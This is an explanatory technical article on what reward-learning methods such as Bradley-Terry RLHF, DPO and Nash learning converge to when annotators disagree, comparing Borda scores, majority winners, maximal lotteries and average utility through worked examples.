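# What reward-learning methods recover when their assumptions are wrong: different goals or noisier versions of one goal

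## Background: noise, bias and different targets in reward learning

Reward learning uses human feedback to estimate what an AI system should aim for. It produces a reward function, which gives each outcome or response a number, with higher numbers meaning better. Developers then train the system to score well on that function. They learn the function from feedback because writing one by hand rarely works. Few people could define a helpful answer precisely, but most can say which of two answers they prefer or write an example themselves.

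Every reward-learning method assumes something about how people produce their feedback. If that assumption is right, more data brings the estimate closer to what people value, but if it is wrong, the estimate may converge to something else. Two methods can then converge to reward functions that recommend opposite actions, even with unlimited feedback from the same people. More data removes noise but not this kind of disagreement, though the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters for any claim that a system has learned what a group of people values.

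### How feedback becomes a reward function

The standard method for large language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its usual form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written answers. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the policy, meaning the model's probabilities of giving each response to each prompt, so that it earns more reward. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step, limits how far training can exploit flaws in the reward model. This is called two-stage RLHF because reward fitting and policy training are separate steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one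 step, without a separate reward model.

Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. This kind of comparison records which answer was preferred, but not how much better it was.

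Ratings do contain an amount, because each person gives an option a number. The simplest estimator averages these numbers. The average indicates how good the option is for people if each rating equals the option's value to the rater plus an error that averages zero, and if a 5 means roughly the same thing to different raters.

Demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, are a third source. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. To do this, it needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depend on what they want. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes in its analysis. Under this model, the probability that a person chooses an action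 grows exponentially with how good the action is, and a parameter β sets how reliably they choose the better action.

For comparisons, the usual behaviour model is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives the probability that a person prefers option a to option b as

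P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Equivalently, r(a) − r(b) equals the log odds of choosing a, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing a to the probability of choosing b.

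Suppose that each time a person chooses, they add a fresh random error to the value of each option and pick the option with the higher total. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are again those of the Bradley-Terry model. The model doesn't distinguish between annotators, so it treats any disagreement between them as random error around one shared reward function, even if they want different things.

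Developers estimate r by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. They do this by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded comparisons. With only two options, the fitted difference in reward is the log odds of the observed share of wins, so an option that wins 73% of its comparisons gets a reward about 1 higher than the other's.

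### Estimator, target, limit and misspecification

An estimator is a procedure that turns feedback data into a reward function or a policy, such as averaging ratings or fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. The target, or estimand, is the quantity that people using the estimator want to measure. They must be able to define it without mentioning the procedure, because if the target were "whatever the reward model learns", no result could miss it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), for example, takes as its target average utility, which is the mean, over the people in a population, of how good an option is for each of them.

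An estimator's limit is the value it converges to as the amount of data grows without bound. When the method's assumptions are true, a good estimator's limit is its target. A method is misspecified when the process that produced the data is not among those the method allows for. Statisticians call the limit in that case the pseudo-true value, and it can differ from the target.

The Bradley-Terry model is usually misspecified. People's choices sometimes form a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a, and no set of scores can reproduce that. More generally, Fang and colleagues point out that a full table of win rates for n options has n(n−1)/2 free entries, whereas the model has n−1 free parameters, so for ten options 9 parameters have to account for 45 win rates. Even if each person follows the model perfectly with their own reward function, their pooled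 choices may not follow it for any single reward function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) warn in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model may also be wrong for datasets in which somebody wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

### Where a misspecified fit converges

A false model does not make maximum likelihood wander. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still converges to some limit when the model is wrong, and whether that limit has any meaning. White credited Peter Huber, whose paper appeared in 1967, with very general conditions under which a limit exists. As for its meaning, the limit is the member of the model class that comes closest to the truth, where Kullback-Leibler divergence measures closeness:

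D(g ‖ f) = Σ g(x) · log( g(x) / f(x) ).

Here g(x) is the true probability of an observation x, f(x) is its probability under the model, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The divergence is the average value of log g(x) − log f(x) when observations are drawn from the true process. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The result takes two steps to derive. Write f_θ for the model with parameter θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average of log f_θ(x) over the observed data. As the data grow, the law of large numbers brings that average to its expectation under the true process, E[log f_θ(x)]. Now split the divergence into two parts:

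D(g ‖ f_θ) = E[log g(x)] − E[log f_θ(x)].

The first part does not contain θ, so the θ that maximizes the expected log probability also minimizes the divergence. Geyer's (2003) lecture notes, *5601 Notes*, describe the limit as the best approximation to the truth that the assumed model permits, rather than the truth itself. "Best" here means best for predicting the data, and White noted that the estimator may or may not be consistent for the parameters that interest the analyst.

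For comparison data, Pukdee and colleagues worked out what the projection looks like. The limit of a Bradley-Terry fit is the reward function r that minimises

Σ w(a,b) · [ p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)) ],

where the sum runs over pairs of options, p is the true rate at which a beats b, q = σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the fitted rate, and w(a,b) is the comparison weight, that is, how often the pair appears in the data. The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a single pair. If some r makes every bracket zero, the weights have no influence on the result, provided that each pair appears at all. If no r does, the fit has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and the weights set the terms of the trade. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It (2025)* derives a projection weighted by pair counts for DPO as well.

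When preferences are circular, the fitted ranking can change with the weight on each pair even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 80% of the time. With equal weights, the fit converges to a three-way tie and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons of a with b as of each other pair, the scores converge to about +0.57 for a, 0 for c and −0.57 for b. If the extra comparisons are of b with c instead, b scores highest.

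The same phenomenon occurs in ordinary regression. *Models as Approximations I (2014)* notes that two studies using the same variables and the same model may estimate different parameter values because their inputs have different distributions. Its sequel, *Models as Approximations II (2016)*, calls an estimated quantity well specified, for a given way in which responses depend on inputs, if its limit is the same for every distribution of the inputs. In reward learning, the inputs are the pairs that annotators see.

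Pukdee and colleagues also observed the convergence in a simulation. They started from choice probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model describes perfectly, then perturbed them so that no such model fits, while keeping the best-fitting reward function the same. They trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each version. On the perturbed data, the typical error in the learned scores, measured against the best-fitting reward function, fell from about 0.25 to 0.07, no worse than on the unperturbed data. But the error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only to 0.066 on the perturbed data, compared with 0.028 on the unperturbed data. Checking only whether the learned scores had stabilised would not have revealed this problem.

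### A worked example

Suppose that all users value a default option at 0, while 70% of them value a single new option at +1 and the other 30% value it at −4. Aouad and colleagues use a family of cases that includes this one to show how a standard reward model can go against average utility.

If users report their values accurately, the average rating converges to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so the new option looks worse than the default.

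If users instead compare the new option with the default, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own values, a supporter picks the new option with probability σ(1), about 0.731, and an opponent picks it with probability σ(−4), about 0.018. The overall win rate is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018, or about 0.517. A single Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled choices converges to the log odds of that rate, log(0.517/0.483), which is about +0.069, so the new option looks better than the default.

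The two answers differ because the logistic curve flattens out. An opponent at −4 already votes against the option 98 times in 100, so a stronger objection can barely change the votes. If the opponents valued the option at −40, average utility would drop to −11.3, but the Bradley-Terry fit would only fall from +0.069 to about +0.047, and it would stay there if they valued the option even lower.

A larger sample does not bring the two methods' estimates together. If every comparison comes from a newly drawn user, the standard error of the fitted value is 1/√(n·p·(1−p)), where p is the win rate. When p is near one half, this is about 2/√n, or 0.02 at 10,000 comparisons. The estimate is then more than three standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.11. Accurate ratings from 10,000 users would give an interval of about −0.545 to −0.455, far below the first.

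In a second population, everybody values the new option at −0.5. The average rating is again −0.5. The win rate is σ(−0.5), about 0.378, and its log odds are also −0.5, so the two methods agree.

| Population | Average rating converges to | Win rate against the default | Bradley-Terry fit converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody at −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | −0.5 | 0.517 | +0.069 |

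The annotators' disagreements in the first population mostly reflect a division between people, whereas those in the second are noise around one shared value, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

In the divided case with only two options, a Bradley-Terry score can match any win rate between 0 and 1, so the fitted model reproduces the pooled choices perfectly and the Kullback-Leibler divergence at the limit is zero. Checking predicted win rates against observed ones would therefore not reveal a problem. The false assumption is about the people whose choices produced the win rate, and it causes an error when someone reads the fitted score as the population's average utility.

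The score of +0.069 is the true log odds that a randomly drawn user picks the new option. Whether it is biased therefore depends on the target. As an estimate of those log odds, it has no bias in the limit, but as an estimate of average utility, it is too high by 0.569. Aouad and colleagues note that, when there are many options, earlier work links the standard fit to the Borda score, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The average rating estimates average utility only if users' ratings are honest and comparable.

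This difference in reward also changes the policy's behaviour. In two-stage RLHF, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ), up to a common factor, where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, a reward of +0.069 roughly doubles the odds of the new option against the default, while a reward of −0.5 divides them by about 150.

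### Noise, non-identifiability and different limits

Sampling noise is the variation in an estimate that comes from using a finite sample. With 100 comparisons in the divided population, the standard error is 0.2, and in about a third of such samples the new option would lose more often than it wins. Two teams running an identical procedure could easily report opposite signs, even though both are estimating the same value, +0.069. Their estimates would tend to get closer with larger samples.

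The usual standard error measures only this variation, and under misspecification it may get even that wrong. Geyer explains the standard correction, the "sandwich" estimator. Two ways of computing how much information the data hold about a parameter give the same number when the model is correct but differ when it is wrong, and the sandwich formula combines them into a valid standard error. This measures how far the estimate is likely to be from its limit. The formula does not include the distance from the limit to the target, so a corrected error bar around +0.069 still gives no information about the distance to −0.5. White derived tests for misspecification.

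Non-identifiability is a different problem. A target is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, which is often not the case. Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function that takes the true reward function and returns what a learner would observe given infinite data. The learner cannot distinguish between reward functions that this function maps to the same observations. For instance, if two reward functions produce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can separate them. Or suppose that annotators compare recipes only with other recipes and poems only with other poems. Raising the score of every recipe by 10 would fit the data just as well. Incidental features of a team's software, such as the starting values of the fit, then determine which of the indistinguishable reward functions the team ends up with.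 A new kind of data helps, such as a few comparisons of recipes with poems in this example.

Two methods can converge to different values even when there is neither noise nor a tie. With the default fixed at 0, the average rating in the 70/30 population converges to −0.5, while the Bradley-Terry fit converges to +0.069. Doubling the sample reduces the uncertainty in each estimate but does not bring them together. Fitting a single shared reward function to both the ratings and the comparisons does not reconcile them either; it produces a compromise that depends on how many of each were used. The solution is to decide which quantity one wants and use a method that converges to it.

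In practice these problems usually occur together, and the size of a disagreement does not show which of them caused it. A gap of 0.57 between two reward models could come from a small sample, an arbitrary choice among tied solutions, or a difference in what the two procedures estimate.

### Which differences between rewards are harmless

Two reward functions can differ and still represent the same goal for practical purposes. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity in a learned reward function is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the application at hand, such as the same optimal policies.

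Adding a constant is the simplest case. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons don't determine their level, and developers set it by convention, for instance by giving the default a score of 0. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't affect which response is best for a given prompt. In tasks with many steps, a bonus of +1 per step is harmless if all episodes are the same length, but if the system can influence when an episode ends, the bonus rewards it for continuing.

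Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also doesn't change the optimal policies. In two-stage RLHF, however, it changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving τ. Aouad and colleagues therefore treat two linear reward functions that differ only by a positive factor as giving the same family of policies, differing only in the strength of the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine the scale of the reward only because the model fixes the size of the random error in people's choices.

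Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, applies to tasks with several steps. Give each state s of the environment an arbitrary number Φ(s), with 0 for states where the task ends, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. The additions cancel along any path. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a path leads from a start with Φ = 2 through a middle state with Φ = 5 to the end. The first step gains 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second step loses 5, which counts as 4.5 after discounting. The total change is −2, which is −Φ(start), and any other path from the same start changes by the same amount. Every policy therefore gains or loses equally, and the best ones remain the best. This means that two reward functions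 can disagree about nearly every individual step and still call for identical behaviour. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, potential shaping reduces to adding a constant for each prompt.

Squeezing large rewards together can change which gamble is better, even though it preserves the ranking of every outcome that is certain. Aouad and colleagues note that two reward functions with the same ordering can lead to different policies once training includes the penalty.

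The two answers in the 70/30 example fail a much weaker test, because they put the default and the new option in opposite orders. The default is 0 in both, so they can't differ by an added constant, and no positive factor turns +0.069 into −0.5. The best policy always gives the new option under one reward function and never gives it under the other.

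## Decide whose preferences count and how to combine them

Whether a system has learned what people value depends on whose preferences are counted and how they are combined into one goal, and collecting more data does not settle either question.

The preferences that count could be those of the annotators, the system's users or everyone its answers affect, and these groups may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Feedback from low-income students alone would teach it to mention the grant more. Pooling feedback can also weight people unequally,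 because an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs counts as much as 1,000 annotators who label one pair each.

After choosing a population, developers still need a rule for when its members disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has compared such rules for centuries. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that fitting one reward function to conflicting comparisons already applies such a rule, even if nobody chose it.

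### Four candidate targets

Here, u_i(a) is how good option a is for person i, and P(a ≻ b) is the probability that a randomly drawn person picks a over b.

In this notation, average utility is

U(a) = mean over people i of u_i(a).

It accounts for how much each person gains or loses, so a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small cost to many. In the Pell Grant example, it favours mentioning the grant. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, regard satisfying users on average as a minimal requirement for a system that serves people who disagree.

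The Borda score carries the name of Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the 18th century:

B(a) = mean over the other options b of P(a ≻ b).

An option scores highly only if it does well across the full set of alternatives. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this favours compromises that few people strongly oppose, and the classic complaint is that it also favours bland options over distinctive ones.

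A majority winner, or Condorcet winner, is an option a for which

P(a ≻ b) > 1/2 for every other option b.

The case for choosing the Condorcet winner is that any other option would lose a direct majority vote against it. However, a Condorcet winner may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. The Copeland rule still produces a ranking in that case, because it orders options by how many majority contests they win. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace split votes with the majority's label before fitting a reward model, which makes a fitted Bradley-Terry model rank options as the Copeland rule does.

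A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options. Let M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a) be the margin by which a beats b. The maximal lottery is the distribution p that achieves

max over p, min over q, of Σ p(a)·q(b)·M(a, b),

where q is any other distribution over the options. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a distribution and draw an option from it, and a random person then picks the better option. A player who uses the maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and describes maximal lotteries as "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

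Suppose that a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time and c beats a 80% of the time. The maximal lottery then gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and each option wins exactly half the time against this mixture. These probabilities depend only on the win rates, while Bradley-Terry scores for a cycle also depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards this equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) writes its objective as

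max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(a)·P(a ≻ b)·π′(b),

where π is the policy being trained and π′ is an opposing policy. Since M = 2P − 1, this has the same solution as the game above. In practice, developers approach the equilibrium by training the policy against earlier versions of itself. The paper also proves that the result is still the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

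The case for maximal lotteries rests partly on their formal properties. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that they pick the majority winner whenever there is one and that they are population-consistent, meaning that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, so would the groups combined.

### A population where the targets disagree

Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A. When choosing between two options, everyone always picks the one they rank higher. A beats both B and C 60% to 40%, and B beats C unanimously.

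The rankings don't reveal how strongly people feel. Two possibilities are:

| Case | Utilities of the 60% (A, B, C) | Utilities of the 40% (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% feel strongly about A | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 |
| The 40% feel strongly about B | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 |

The targets then give these results:

| Target | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
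| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Average utility, 60% feel strongly about A | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 | A |
| Average utility, 40% feel strongly about B | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.20 | B |

B has the highest Borda score because it is nobody's last choice. The maximal lottery picks A every time, although A is the last choice of 40% of people. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that NLHF has an equilibrium without randomness exactly when a majority winner exists, and that it then picks that winner. In that case, an option that only a minority prefers to the winner gets no probability, however large the minority is.

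Changing who counts can change each of these results. The majority winner and the maximal lottery are both A once the group that ranks A first exceeds 50% of the population, but A has the highest Borda score only once that group exceeds two-thirds. A has the highest average utility once the group exceeds about 27% if its members feel strongly about A, or about 91% if the other group feels strongly about B. Recruiting slightly different annotators could therefore change the Borda winner but not the majority winner, or the reverse.

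### Why a Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda score

With unlimited comparisons of uniformly sampled pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for pooled human feedback. Much of the mathematics is older, and Halpern and colleagues find the central equation in Zermelo's work.

The proof starts from the best-fitting scores. Raising the score r(a) improves the fit on pairs where a wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it on pairs where a wins less often. At the optimum these effects cancel, so predicted and actual wins have the same total:

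Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a ≻ b), with both sums over the options b other than a.

With n options, the right-hand side is (n − 1)·B(a). Now add 1/2 to both sides, as if a also met itself and won half the time. The left-hand side becomes f(r(a)), where

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), with the sum over all n options.

This function is the same for every option, and it increases with t because σ is increasing. An option with a higher score therefore always has a higher Borda score.

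In the 60/40 population, the fit gives B a score of about +0.31 and C a score of about −1.24 when A's score is set to 0. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, but the true figures are 40% and 100%. The errors cancel, so B's total is 1.4 wins in both the model and the data. If developers first replaced each split vote with the majority's label, a fit to the same people's choices would rank A first instead.

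The theorem requires that each option has its own free score, that pairs are sampled uniformly, and that the fit has a finite optimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. If data collectors instead draw both options of each pair independently from a non-uniform distribution, the fit ranks options by a Borda score that gives more weight to comparisons with frequently sampled options. A real reward model computes scores from shared parameters, so it may not follow the Borda order exactly. Halpern and colleagues report constructed cases in which a model restricted to linear functions of fixed features reverses a unanimous preference.

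The same ordering carries over to the policy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that, without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, two-stage RLHF puts all its probability on the option with the highest Borda score, while NLHF chooses according to the maximal lottery. With the penalty, RLHF multiplies an option's reference probability by a larger factor the higher its Borda score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO orders these factors the same way.

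### When Borda scores and average utility agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the Borda score and average utility to rank options identically. For each option, take the difference between a person's utility and the population's average. The rankings match if these differences are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, and if small gaps between them are possible. People may disagree a great deal, as long as they disagree to the same extent and in the same way about every option. The theorem covers only the order of the options, not how far apart they are.

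The condition fails when people disagree more about one option than another. In the 70/30 population described earlier, for example, people disagree sharply about the new option but all value the default at 0.

The direction of the error comes from how each person's preferences are counted. Each person contributes an option's percentile in their own ranking to its Borda score, but contributes their actual utility for the option to its average utility. Moving from a person's second choice to their first therefore adds the same amount to the Borda score whether the improvement is trivial or enormous. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the Borda score underweights extreme utilities if a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve.

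Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, and no type wants it much. But it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, which gives it the highest Borda score, so DPO favours it.

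Shirali and colleagues also looked for such conflicts in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party valued each answer, then asked which single answer would represent everyone best. The Borda score ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the utilities from how often each group gave each answer, using a choice model similar to Bradley-Terry.

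The conflict can arise even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example, much like the case above in which the 60% feel strongly about A. The Borda winner in their example is still not the option with the highest average utility.

### Why comparisons cannot identify average utility

Changing the fitting method does not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover even the ranking of options by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

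The proof uses two options and two populations. Option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value b at +3 and half at −1, so its average utility is +1. In the other, half value b at +1 and half at −3, so its average utility is −1. If people always pick what is better for them, b wins exactly half its comparisons in both populations. An algorithm therefore receives the same data from both and returns the same ranking, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

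Noise in people's choices carries information about how strong their preferences are, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more, but this doesn't help if each person makes only one comparison. At any sample size, the 70/30 population produces the same anonymous data as one in which everybody values the new option at +0.069, although average utility is negative in the 70/30 population and positive in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for every continuous choice model when there are at least two options and two types of user.

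The cause is again the bend in the logistic curve. If the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with its utility advantage, people's average probability would determine their average advantage. Further assumptions can restore identification. For example, Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator relies on a symmetry assumption about how people's utilities vary.

### How much average utility a method can lose

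An algorithm that can't identify the best option might still reliably find a good one. Gölz and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call distortion:

distortion = (highest average utility any allowed policy achieves) / (average utility of the learned policy),

taking the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 5 means that in some population people get only a fifth of what they could have had.

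Their analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). The number β, which they call the temperature, is the same for everybody and sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. Someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 73% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% of the time if β = 5. The analysis also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can give any probabilities to the responses, apart from an explicit limit on its distance from the reference policy. The bounds use the quantity

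K = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. The more the curve bends over the range that people's utilities cover, the larger K is.

| Method and assumptions | Distortion | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person, many options | At least K | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
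| NLHF, with or without a limit on distance from the reference policy | At most K | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| RLHF, no such limit, both options in a pair drawn independently | At most K² | 1.17 | 6.42 | 25.0 |
| RLHF, with such a limit | Can grow exponentially with β | – | – | – |

NLHF therefore has the best guarantee possible for anonymous data. The proof is short. Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines, which gives, for any two options,

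P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β·(U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over the options that these two policies choose makes its left-hand side at least 0. The best policy's average utility is then at most K = 1/(4ℓ) times that of the NLHF policy. The bound for RLHF is K² because its proof uses the straight lines twice. K² may overstate RLHF's true distortion, but that distortion exceeds K whenever there are three or more options, and for large β it is at least about β.

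To prove that no method can do better than K, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every win rate is 50%. With β = 5, for example, about 2.5% of people could value one option at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and the others at 0.01. That option's average utility is then 0.0247, about 2.5 times as high as any other's, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

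The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Suppose c is popular and appears in nearly all comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The limit on distance from the reference policy then stops the trained policy from choosing c often, so it mostly has to choose between a and b. The scores of a and b come almost entirely from comparisons with c and can put the two in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. If data collectors choose the two options of a pair jointly instead of independently, RLHF's distortion may be unbounded, even for a fixed β.

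The bounds don't imply that NLHF does better than RLHF in every population. The 70/30 population fits the bounds' assumptions with β = 5 if supporters value the default at 0 and the new option at 0.2, while opponents value the default at 0.8 and the new option at 0. Average utility is then 0.24 for the default and 0.14 for the new option. The new option wins 51.7% of comparisons, so NLHF and RLHF without a distance limit both choose it and achieve 58% of the highest possible average utility. In the 60/40 population, if the 40% feel strongly about B, NLHF chooses A, with an average utility of 0.18, while RLHF chooses B, with 0.52. Neither bound guarantees anything in that population because people there never make mistakes, which corresponds to an infinite β.

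According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), NLHF's guarantee also covers only the population as a whole, not its subgroups, and learning a separate lottery for every combination of K overlapping groups could require up to 2^K lotteries.

### What identified annotators make possible

The impossibility result depends on anonymity. If developers know which labels come from the same person or type of person, they can recover more.

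Shirali and colleagues use data in which each annotator's comparisons come in pairs. These data let them estimate how often a single person would pick a given option both times, which is the average of p² over people, where p is a person's probability of picking it. Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p, and from that an approximate variance of people's reward differences. They add this variance to the DPO formula as a correction. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, whereas corrected DPO favoured the responses with the highest average utility. The correction is only the first term of a series, so it is less reliable when a minority lies far out on the flat part of the curve, as in the 70/30 population.

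The average utility difference can be recovered exactly if every type of user labels every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person picks the new option are e^d, where d is that person's utility difference. The odds that everyone picks it, against everyone rejecting it, are the product of the individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of the differences. For a panel of ten people who represent the 70/30 population, the differences sum to 7 × 1 + 3 × (−4) = −5, so the log odds of unanimous acceptance against unanimous rejection are −5. Dividing by ten gives the average utility difference, −0.5.

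However, this panel would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO cannot avoid some such waste. With more than three types of user, a loss that depends on the compared responses only through the policy and the reference policy can converge to the right policy only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models and relabelling the data with the average. This uses all the labels, but developers must know each person's type and train several models.

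The researchers tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a standard fit. The policy matched it on 71.7%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The researchers sampled simulated labels repeatedly until all three types agreed, so the comparison does not account for how much labelling it would take to get unanimous labels from real people.

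Another option is to ask the same person the same question repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, found that the number of repetitions needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options, and that no method can improve on this rate. The obvious method, which fits each person's utilities within their permitted range and then averages them, can need on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. Forcing extreme estimates back into the range biases them, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias.

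Their better methods use the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here p^k is the probability that an option wins k comparisons in a row, so d repetitions provide estimates of the first d terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. In the 70/30 population, the average of the truncated series is +0.034 with one repetition and +0.023 with four. It turns slightly negative with five and reaches about −0.27 with twenty, approaching a limit of −0.5. Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that randomly varies how many repetitions it uses. In one of their simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 repetitions per person and task on average.

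These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, but someone who sees the same pair five times may remember their earlier answer. Existing datasets also contain few repetitions. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Asking each person about different pairs can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences vary across a population if utilities depend on known features of the responses and some further conditions hold.

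### Whether average utility is the right target

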